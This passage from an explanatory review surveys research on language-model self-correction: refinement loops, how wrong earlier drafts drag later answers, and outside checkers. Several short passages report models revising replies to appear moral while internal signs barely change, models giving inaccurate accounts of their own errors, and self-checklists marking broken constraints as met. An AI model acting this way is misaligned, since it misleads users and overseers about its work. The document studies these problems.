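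In school mathematics, a single answer with step-by-step reasoning did as well as the whole self-refinement loop. The better evidence for self-refinement comes from AQUA and MATH, where it gained 8.2 and 6.7 points and step-by-step reasoning gained nothing. But the main comparison doesn't include majority voting over the same number of generations, and majority voting beat mutual critique in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

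The results for Reflexion suggest that self-critique should not be treated as a single method. Without its tools, Reflexion did worse on five of the six tests, including a drop of 18.8 points in school mathematics. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models became stuck on wrong outputs.

They also found only limited gains for models that already reason at length before they answer. This fits the losses Liu and Meng found in GPT-5 and several other models. A reasoning model may already have made the corrections it can before giving its first answer.

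Research from late 2026 has not overturned this conclusion. *From Stages to States* (2026) describes a method for answering questions about images in which a model repeatedly re-evaluates an explicit record of its reasoning. One round of refinement raised accuracy by 0.04 to 3.62 points, depending on the test and the model. Later rounds added little, and no combination of test and model ever rose more than 4.91 points above its starting accuracy. The literature review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) likewise concludes that self-correction is limited without outside feedback.

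### Whether stronger models correct fewer mistakes

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found signs that better models are worse at correcting themselves. Three older models answered 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, then tried to correct the answers they had got wrong.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Corrected in one round | 5 of 30 (17%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |
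| Corrected within three rounds | 6 of 30 (20%) | 114 of 168 (68%) | 90 of 148 (61%) |
| Recognised as wrong in a separate test | 17 of 30 (57%) | 137 of 168 (82%) | 15 of 148 (10%) |

DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes, so the one-round difference could be due to chance, but the gap after three rounds is too large for that. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned wrongly, and such mistakes are harder to notice on a second reading.

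This does not mean that DeepSeek was worse at correction, because the three models were correcting different problems. DeepSeek had probably solved on its first attempt most of the problems that GPT-3.5 fixed on a later one. The few that remained were hard even for the strongest model. If the answer key contains mistakes, some of those 30 answers may have been right.

The pattern still matters for strong models, because they can turn few right answers into wrong ones before another round lowers their accuracy. At each model's accuracy and one-round correction rate, the limit is 1.1% of right answers for DeepSeek and 13.6% for GPT-3.5. Li retested only wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether either model stayed below its limit.

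Claude 3 Haiku's results raise doubts about how much the critique itself contributes. The model corrected 43 answers in one round, but when asked directly in the separate test, it labelled only 15 as wrong. It therefore corrected at least 28 answers that it did not identify as mistakes in that test. It may have solved those problems again and got them right the second time.

GPT-3.5 recognised far more of its mistakes but corrected a slightly smaller share. Its high recognition rate may partly reflect a tendency to call answers wrong, which the test could not rule out because it included no right answers. When the models also had to locate the faulty step and use it as a hint, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude. DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8, although Li writes that such hints hurt every model.

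### Training a model to revise

Prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned, so researchers have also trained models to criticise and revise. Kamoi and colleagues found that this training worked in many tasks when there was a lot of training data. The SelFee system learned from 178,000 examples of feedback written by ChatGPT, and another system learned from about 100,000 written by people.

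A model trained to correct its own work needs no outside help when it revises, but its critiques draw on information that people or a stronger model supplied earlier. This makes the method difficult to apply to the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from. The method is also harder to test fairly, because if developers train the revision step but not the first answer, an improvement between rounds may only reflect the extra training. In Tie and colleagues' comparison, models trained to self-correct generally did worse than prompt-based methods, possibly because the trained models were smaller.

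Zhang and colleagues used a much cheaper method, training the GPT models on ten examples and the Llama model on four. In each example, the model answered a simple question correctly and kept its answer when asked to think again. The training took three minutes and cost less than a cent. Afterwards, none of the three models in the table lost accuracy on the yes/no questions.

| Model | Right answers changed, before and after training | Wrong answers changed, before and after training |
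|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3% → 0% | 29% → 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0% → 0% | 52% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% → 0% | 68% → 2% |

The last column, again calculated from the reported accuracies, shows that the training had two different effects. GPT-4o stopped changing right answers to wrong ones and kept most of its ability to correct wrong answers, so its accuracy rose by 4.1 points when it revised. The other two models almost stopped changing their answers, and their accuracy barely moved.

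Some of GPT-4o's new behaviour also transferred to other tasks. In programming, revision lowered its score by 6.8 points before the training and raised it by 3.2 afterwards. In the household simulation, revision still lowered its score by 20.2 points, nearly as much as before. Learning to keep a right answer to a short question evidently did little to stop it from abandoning a working plan.

None of these models corrected a larger share of its wrong yes/no answers after the training. Examples of keeping an answer cannot teach a model how to find a better one.

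### Output that satisfies the critic but not the user

A loop usually stops when the critic finds no more problems, so the final output depends on the critic's standards. If the critic accepts a mistake, as ChatGPT did with most of its wrong answers in mathematics, more rounds add no feedback that would correct it. The same weakness appeared in Kruthof's experiments, where the model's own checklist marked constraints as met in proposals that broke them.

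Revision over several rounds can also improve the requested quality while another gets worse. When Javaji and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-OSS-20B for more readable code, the code's readability score rose from 8.64 to 9.10 over twelve rounds. But the programs passed most tests in the first round and few or none after several revisions. A critic that judged only readability would have missed this decline.

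A model acting as judge can miss the same flaws as the model that critiqued the work. *Self-Refine* used GPT-4 to score some of the results, including GPT-4's own revisions. GPT-4's preferences correlated well with people's, at 82% for sentiment, 71% for conversation and 68% for acronyms. But a model that revises text to fit its own preferences will tend to score higher with a judge that shares them, so part of the gain may disappear when people read the result. The blind comparisons by human judges are better evidence of whether the revisions improved the text.

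*Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) cites research in which models revised their answers to appear morally correct, while the signs of immorality in their internal activity hardly diminished. This may not matter to someone who needs only an acceptable reply, but it matters more to someone who uses the revised reply to predict how the model will answer the next question.

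Models' explanations of their mistakes need the same caution. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared what six models wrote about their own errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the written accounts could differ from the measured results. Similarly, GPT-3.5 attributed its mistake about Christina's gift bags to a figure that was correct.

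## Why do earlier mistakes in the context pull later rounds off course?

To revise an answer, a model has to read it, and a wrong answer in the context gives the model both something to criticise and a pattern to continue. Models write by predicting what comes next, and a text that sets up a problem in one way usually continues in the same way. If the context already takes the absent friends off Christina's guest list, the model is likely to calculate with 12 guests again, even when the latest message asks for a correction.

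This tendency lets a model pick up a format from a few examples or finish a half-written proof, but it helps only when the context is right. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing a model's answers to the same problem with and without an earlier attempt in the context.

### Solving a problem after reading a wrong solution

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model solved the problems without a draft, and again after reading one or two wrong drafts. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so some models read their own work and others read another model's. The prompt included instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution.

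The table shows the results for six of the models on problems from two student mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025.

| Accuracy | AIME, clean start | AIME, one wrong draft | AIME, two wrong drafts | HMMT, clean start | HMMT, one wrong draft | HMMT, two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
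| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

The AIME scores come from only ten problems, each attempted 16 times. Adding one wrong draft to the context reduced GPT-5's right answers from 142 to 141 out of 160, and those of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 83 to 28.

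These figures overstate the effect on an ordinary test, because the researchers kept only problems that the draft-writing models solved some of the time. From a clean start, GPT-OSS-20B solved 72.7% of the full set of 30 AIME problems, compared with 51.9% of the ten they kept. On easier problems, models write fewer wrong drafts.

Part of GPT-OSS-20B's loss also came from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, it scored 41.3% on the AIME problems after a wrong draft, so the draft alone accounts for about 11 of the 34 points it lost. But the instruction doesn't explain the effect in general. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78.3% to about 40% with or without the instruction, and on graduate-level science questions Qwen3-32B scored higher with it (34.2%) than without it (22.7%).

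GPT-OSS-20B corrected 17.5% of the wrong AIME drafts, but it solved 51.9% of the same problems when it started clean, with no draft to read. Reading a wrong draft therefore cut its success rate by about two thirds, which the correction rate alone would not reveal.

Right drafts had the opposite effect and raised its accuracy to 73.1%. The model therefore corrected 17.5% of wrong drafts and spoiled 26.9% of right ones. If both rates stayed constant, repeated revision would settle at an accuracy of 39%, below the 52% of a clean start. The same calculation gives 41%, 31% and 47% for the other three sets of competition problems, where clean starts reached 52%, 40% and 59%.

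Cheng and colleagues found this kind of decline when they had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refine its own answers. Its average accuracy fell gradually from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers became steadily more accurate as the number of answers grew.

### Mistakes with the same structure

Accuracy could drop because the model is following the draft or because the prompt is long and confusing. The Game of 24 allows a more direct test of whether the model follows the draft, because a program can turn each solution into a tree of operations and measure the distance between two trees. That distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other.

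Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a wrong draft proposes (1 + 2) × 3 × 4, which makes 36 instead of 24. Changing one multiplication to an addition gives a correct solution, (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. Another solution, (3 + 1) × (4 + 2), has a different structure and takes several changes to reach.

After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote for the same puzzles from a clean start. The gap remained when Cheng and colleagues removed a sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. A solution can be close to a wrong draft and still be right, as the example shows, but accuracy also fell by 20 to 43 percentage points for all eight models that attempted these puzzles.

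### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

To check whether models were simply failing to notice the mistake, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test, this time stating several times in the prompt, in capital letters, that the draft was incorrect and telling the model not to copy the draft's final answer.

Labelling the draft usually improved accuracy but rarely restored it to the clean-start level. Accuracy remained below that level in 42 of the 48 combinations of six models and eight tasks. On the science questions, Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% after an unlabelled draft, 64.9% after a labelled one and 66.8% from a clean start. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the label.

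The label even lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on all four sets of competition problems. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy was 43.8% after an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% after a labelled one. The prompt still included an instruction to go through the draft and look for errors, so the label added information about the draft without reducing the models' exposure to it.

Five of the six exceptions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where most models did better with a labelled draft than from a clean start. Its questions have four options, so learning that one is wrong makes the question easier. Ruling out one number helps very little in a competition problem with a numerical answer.

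In runs where a model had correctly judged an unlabelled draft to be wrong, Nemotron-7B beat its clean-start accuracy on all four sets of competition problems, scoring 83.1% against 67.8% on AIME 2025. GPT-OSS-20B still fell short of its own clean-start accuracy on all four, by 8.6 to 23.8 points.

Selecting these runs favours the models, because a model that spots the error in a draft is probably doing well on that problem anyway. This weakens the evidence that Nemotron-7B benefited from the draft, but strengthens the evidence that the draft still influenced GPT-OSS-20B after the model rejected it.

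### A long history with mistakes in it

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied histories much longer than a single draft. Their conversations ran for a hundred rounds or more, with a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number, and in each round the user names a word whose number the model must add to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total should be 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

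Nearly all the models got the first round right, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 rounds in more than half of its runs. The researchers scored each update separately, so a model that correctly added −5 to a wrong total still got credit for that round. Accuracy on single updates fell as the conversation went on, whereas a constant error rate would have kept it level.

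To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's past answers themselves and chose how many would be wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at round 100, so increasing model size largely removed the effect of length. But these models became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, possibly because they are better at continuing patterns in the context.

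These models answered without writing out any reasoning. When the Qwen3 models used thinking mode, their accuracy at round 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

That seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose models all reasoned before answering. The results probably differ because the tasks did not make the models rely on the earlier text to the same degree. In the running-total task, a model can work from the dictionary and the list of words and ignore its old answers. A model that has to check a draft step by step must work through the mistake before it starts its own solution. If so, reasoning protects a model from earlier mistakes much more when it leads to an independent calculation than when it consists of examining the earlier attempt.

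When told to recheck their totals in every round, Gemma 3 models that reasoned in writing became more accurate in the early rounds. But the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Deleting old rounds worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when only the most recent rounds stayed in the context, and a shorter window helped more. This suits a running total because the next step needs only the latest total and the next word. But if a user stated a constraint at the beginning of a conversation, the same rule would delete it.

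It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning causes failures in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs in three tests of AI agents and judged that something similar to self-conditioning had happened in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of those runs, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. For example, an agent might repeat a failed search because it is copying its history or because it can't find a better option.

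### One wrong number, carried forward

An earlier mistake can also persist without making new ones more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count of the records. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When the experimenter added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it.

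In the recursion, the local error here is zero and the propagation factor is 1, so a mistake neither grows nor shrinks. When the experimenter put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The supplied count is close to the ideal hint in Xu and colleagues' theorem, since it stopped the inherited error and introduced no new error. But the experimenter had to know the true count and supply it at every step.

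A single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. No runs had errors when the exact count was added before every message, while 19 had errors with neutral text of the same length. When the experimenter gave the exact count only once, after the first error, five of the 15 affected runs never recovered. Four recovered but later failed again, and four recovered and stayed correct until the end.

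Repeating the task's rules before every record also led to mistakes. In a separate test with eight runs, the model made a mistake in recognising repeated records within the first 25 steps every time, but made none that early without the reminder. The evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, but it shows that even accurate and relevant text between rounds can disrupt what the model was doing correctly.

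### Removing the model's earlier replies

If old replies cause the trouble, one possible remedy is to delete them and keep the user's messages. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. Scores rose by 0.223 on choosing the right function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved.

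A shorter context did not explain the gains. On a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with that word repeated to the length of the original reply.

The researchers took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and regenerated the final answer with and without the earlier replies, to account for answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than regenerating with them in place. This is strong evidence that the earlier replies hurt the answers in those conversations, although the researchers had selected the conversations for their poor results.

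Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time and replayed the rest of the conversation with the same user messages. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six replies to try in each conversation, some of these improvements must be due to chance. A stricter test on Qwen3-14B compared 219 replacements with reruns that kept the original reply. The replacement did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and equally well in 127.

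The harmful replies were not concentrated near the end of the conversation, so deleting only the latest reply would miss many of them. Deleting every reply is also a poor rule, because the user's later messages may refer to a half-finished program in one of them.

### Revising or filtering a draft before using it

Another approach is to clean up the draft and keep what is useful. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In the first, the model revises the draft, then solves the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, it writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, extracts the draft steps that look correct and fit the strategy, then solves the problem with only those steps.

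The table gives the average accuracy of the same six open models on four of the tasks. Every original draft was wrong.

| Task | Clean start | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Revised first | Filtered first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 59.2% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 33.1% | 47.4% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-I) | 69.1% | 51.2% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
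| Game of 24 | 77.6% | 46.3% | 65.0% | 62.8% | 77.7% |

Filtering brought accuracy back to roughly the clean-start level on three of the four tasks, while revising did so only in mathematics. When revising, the model reads the wrong draft, so it may repeat the error. Filtering, by contrast, starts from a strategy that the draft could not have influenced.

Neither revising nor filtering clearly beat a clean start on average, and both need more generations, two for revising and three for filtering. If someone knows a draft is wrong, discarding it takes fewer generations and works about as well. Filtering would be worth the extra generations if it also preserved the benefit of correct drafts, but this comparison included no correct drafts.

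### Training a model to start again

A model that can tell correct drafts from wrong ones should reuse the correct ones and discard the rest. Cheng and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS-20B to do this with 80,000 examples. Half showed a wrong draft, a verdict that it was wrong, and then a solution the model had written from scratch. The other half showed a correct draft, a verdict that it was correct, and the draft's own answer.

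The next table shows accuracy before and after this training. The long-run accuracy in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Problems | Clean start, before training | After a wrong draft | After a right draft | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 39% → 45% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 41% → 29% |
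| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 31% → 26% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 47% → 35% |

The training helped after wrong drafts, but the gain was large only on AIME 2024. After correct drafts, accuracy fell by 22 to 28 points on all four sets, even though half of the training examples had shown the model reusing correct drafts. On three of the sets, this loss outweighs the gain, and repeated revision would settle at a lower accuracy than before the training.

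The training also weakened the link between rounds. The propagation factor, which is the gap between accuracy after a right draft and accuracy after a wrong one, fell from about 0.56 to between 0.10 and 0.28. This is a clear success by the standard of Theorem 6.4, but the model stopped benefiting from its good drafts in exchange for somewhat less harm from its bad ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for right final answers but did not require it to start afresh, raised its accuracy after wrong drafts by only 1.9 to 5.0 points.

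### Short summaries between rounds

A summary keeps some information from earlier attempts but drops most of their text. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Parallel-Distill-Refine. The model first writes several independent drafts. It then either condenses them into a short summary of agreements, contradictions and open questions, or selects a few to pass on. The next round starts from this material alone, and the last round produces a single answer.

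They compared the method with one long answer and with sequential refinement, in which the model improves a single answer over several rounds. For OpenAI's o3-mini, with about 49,000 tokens on the path to the final answer, the results were:

| Accuracy of o3-mini | One long answer | Sequential refinement | Parallel-Distill-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 73.5% | 77.1% | 82.9% |

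Sequential refinement did better than a single long answer in this experiment, whereas GPT-OSS-20B got worse as it refined its work. So earlier attempts don't always do more harm than good, and their effect depends on the model and the prompt. This experiment's prompt included an instruction to treat the earlier answer as unverified, but none to judge each step.

The budget in this comparison leaves out the drafts that the method discards, so it measures waiting time better than total computation. When Madaan and colleagues gave both methods about 442,000 tokens in total on AIME 2024, Parallel-Distill-Refine reached 90.6% accuracy and 17 rounds of sequential refinement reached 90.4%. The parallel method was faster because only 172,000 of its tokens had to be generated one after another. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with a majority vote over the same number of drafts.

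Summarising can still reduce the influence of bad drafts. On AIME 2025, with a thinking budget of about 16,000 tokens per call, o3-mini scored 84.8% when each round passed on a summary and 71.9% when it passed on two random drafts. The difference was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (84.4% and 80.6%). When the researchers passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy dropped sharply for both models, especially for o3-mini.

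On four difficult AIME problems, summarizing Gemini's first drafts sometimes recovered a correct answer that few of them had reached. On one problem, only three of the 32 first drafts were right, but the final answer was right in 10 of 16 runs. A majority vote could easily have missed that answer. On a second problem, three drafts were again right, but the final answer was right in only three runs. On the other two, no first draft or final answer was right. Madaan and colleagues suggest that on one of these two, the summary gave too much weight to a wrong pattern, which later rounds then reinforced.

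Training can improve Parallel-Distill-Refine without the losses seen in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of ordinary problems and problems it solved from a condensed set of drafts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 75.8% to 80.8% with Parallel-Distill-Refine, and from 67.5% to 70.0% with one long answer. Some of this gain may come from the extra training itself.

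### Voting at every step

All these remedies deal with mistakes already in the history. A system can also try to keep mistakes out by generating several candidates at every step and passing on only the most common one.

In theory, voting among several candidates at each step can make a long task far more reliable. By LeCun's formula, a 1% risk of a fatal error per step leaves a task of 1,000 steps almost no chance of success. With three independent candidates per step, the vote can go wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to 74%.

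The calculation assumes that the candidates make mistakes independently. If a model tends to make the same mistake each time, the vote will repeat it. Sinha and colleagues tried voting in every round of the running-total task with Gemma 3 12B, using enough candidates to match the number of tokens the model would have used for written reasoning. Voting raised accuracy only slightly, while written reasoning helped much more.

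Candidates that share a history are more likely to agree on a wrong answer, because they all start from the same earlier mistakes. Giving each candidate only the current state and the next instruction would remove most of the influence of those mistakes, though a wrong number in the current state would still cause errors in all of them.

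## What changes when each round is checked from outside?

An outside check, such as running tests or a solver, can sometimes remove a mistake that most of a model's candidate answers share, which voting among those candidates can't do. Repeated revision could push error towards zero if the checker never erred. But real checkers miss some mistakes and reject some correct work, and a model may be unable to fix a wrong answer even after a checker flags it.

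### A perfect checker

Suppose a perfect checker examines every answer, and the model revises only those that the checker rejects. No right answer ever changes, so the corruption rate k is 0. Each round leaves a share 1 − c of the wrong answers uncorrected. If a share p of the answers is right at the start, then after t rounds

accuracy = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − p)

With c = 0.30 and p = 0.60, accuracy rises to 72%, 80%, 86%, 90% and 93% over five rounds, and to 99% after ten. With a corruption rate of 0.05, it would level off at 85.7%. In Xu and colleagues' recursion, a perfect checker makes the local error η zero and the propagation factor γ equal to 1 − c. The hints in Theorem 6.4 cannot do this because the theorem leaves η unchanged. Some early self-correction experiments met the condition by using known answers to decide when to stop, so Huang and colleagues discounted their gains.

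The formula also applies to each problem separately, with its own c. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% only if every problem has some chance of correction, and hard problems can take many rounds. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that for some problems, 1% or fewer of a model's attempts are correct. At 1% per round, a wrong answer needs 69 rounds for an even chance of correction and 459 for a 99% chance. If a model keeps rewriting the same wrong program, c is effectively zero, and more rounds won't help even with a perfect checker.

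*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives a similar result for loops in which a formal verifier, a program that proves properties of code, checks the model's output. If δ is the chance that a step reduces the error, the loop needs about 4/δ steps to finish, or 20 steps when δ is 0.2.

### How small error rates bring back a ceiling

A formula by Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, separates the checker's mistakes from the model's. It amounts to splitting each rate into two factors:

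c = share of wrong answers that the checker rejects × share of those that revision fixes

k = share of right answers that the checker rejects × share of those that revision breaks

Suppose that a revision fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and breaks a right one 20% of the time. Without a checker, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would stay there, because each round would fix 12% of all answers (0.40 × 0.30) and break another 12% (0.60 × 0.20). The table shows where accuracy would settle with a checker, both when the loop ends at the first acceptance and when it continues.

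| Checker | First acceptance ends the loop | Every answer gets a new check in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Misses 10% of wrong answers | 89.2% | 100% |
| Rejects 5% of right answers | 100% | 96.8% |
| Does both | 88.9% | 96.4% |

When acceptance ends the loop, a missed error is final. The checker has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer at each check, so 27% of the answers that start out wrong end up accepted and still wrong. A false alarm only adds rounds, because the loop continues until the checker accepts a version. When every answer is checked again in every round, a missed error can be caught later, but false alarms keep turning right answers into wrong ones.

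The last column assumes that the checker's verdicts on the same answer are independent. A fixed set of tests always gives the same verdict on the same program, so running it again can't reveal a bug it has missed.

Missed errors do the most damage on hard problems. If a revision succeeds only 1% of the time and the checker misses 10% of wrong answers, about 92% of initially wrong answers are eventually accepted while still wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a similar pattern in programming. Models wrote a program from scratch each time until one passed a set of tests, and a larger hidden set then showed which of the accepted programs worked.

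Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the first set of tests and fail the second. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. If accepting a buggy program did more harm than accepting a correct one did good, the best number of attempts could be zero. A proof checker imposes no such limit, because any proof it accepts is valid.

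For loops that start afresh after each rejection, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) puts the ceiling at

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where T and F are the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts. If p is 0.4, T is 0.9 and F is 0.47, the ceiling is 56%. Checking each answer many times and taking the majority verdict can lower it. A wrong answer that passes a single check 60% of the time will pass nearly every large majority vote, and in one of the paper's examples this cuts the ceiling to 50%. In another, where each right answer passes a single check only 60% of the time, majority verdicts raise the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

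Dastidar measured the factors in a commercial system that edits spreadsheets. After Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, a separate program recalculated every formula, and a small trained model compared the results with the task. Across 400 tasks, this check caught about 8 of 41 faulty workbooks (20%), and Claude fixed 6 of those (75%), which raised accuracy from 89.75% to 91.25%. Dastidar observed no false alarms that broke a correct workbook.

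The company that sells the system ran this test itself. In preliminary runs where Claude also made the comparison, the loop rescued two workbooks instead of six. This suggests that a separate checker is useful even when it is much smaller.

### Finding the mistake and fixing it

A model can be told that its answer is wrong without being told where the mistake is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported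 that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

The researchers then supplied the error's true location and had PaLM 2 rewrite that step and continue from there. For comparison, they tried random locations.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers corrupted, true location | Right answers corrupted, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
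| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving the true location of the mistake helped on every task, although most wrong answers were still wrong after this one attempt. Some right answers became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and rewriting it may lose that answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates of correction and loss seen on the shuffled objects task, an accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6% but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

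Newer models are much better at noticing that a solution is wrong. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4.1 checked a smaller model's solutions to hard competition problems without seeing the answer key and missed about 5% of the wrong ones.

Noticing a mistake is not enough, though. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), from October 2026, works out when a second attempt at every flagged answer pays. The gain in right answers per flag is

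share of flags that are correct × share of those answers that a retry fixes − share of flags that are false × share of those answers that a retry breaks

For example, suppose 70% of flags are correct, a retry fixes 20% of the wrong answers, and it breaks 50% of the right ones. For every hundred flags, the retries then fix 14 answers and break 15, a net loss of one. In the paper's test of 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer added 8 right answers overall. Using further evidence to choose between the first and second attempts added 15, which raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system also diagnosed the type of mistake to guide the retry, but was right only 59% of the time.

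The experiments with labelled wrong drafts also support this, since telling a model that a draft was wrong rarely restored its clean-start accuracy. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studies models that edit code for drawings, recommends evaluating a checker's verdicts and its advice separately, because a checker can be good at one and poor at the other. It also found that the same checker could help one model and hinder another.

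### Tests that reject correct programs

Programs suit outside checking because a computer can run them, but in many systems a model writes the tests. In one method, the model writes a second program that is slow but simple. The system then runs both programs on small inputs and treats any difference in output as a bug in the main program. If the bug is actually in the slow program, the test rejects correct code.

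In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models received such false alarms on 182 programming-contest problems. The table compares their method with two others that each ran for 20 rounds.

| Method | GPT-5.2: problems with false alarms on correct code | GPT-5.2: final accuracy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: problems with false alarms on correct code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: final accuracy |
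|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | – | 62.7% | – | 27.4% |
| ConTested (model writes tests) | 104.6 | 55.6% | 48.4 | 16.2% |
| TextGrad (model writes criticism) | 113.2 | 69.9% | 50.4 | 31.5% |
| ExeCRE | 14.0 | 72.8% | 7.4 | 32.5% |

A false alarm doesn't always lead to a harmful revision. GPT-5.2 solved about 114 of the problems at the first attempt, and TextGrad produced false alarms on about as many problems. Accuracy still rose by 7 points, so most of those alarms can't have done lasting damage. ConTested produced slightly fewer false alarms, but its final accuracy was 7 points lower than at the first attempt, a net loss of about 13 problems. Dong and colleagues counted false alarms but not how many revisions broke a correct program. They also had the same model write and repair ConTested's tests, whereas its designers used a stronger model or a person for the repairs.

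ExeCRE reduces false alarms by estimating which slow programs are reliable. The model writes ten of them, and the system compares their outputs on hundreds of random inputs. A simple majority vote on each input can pick the wrong answer. Suppose a coupon requires an order of at least $25 with at least three items. Three of seven programs get this right, two require more than $25, and two require more than three items. For an order of three items costing exactly $25, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones.

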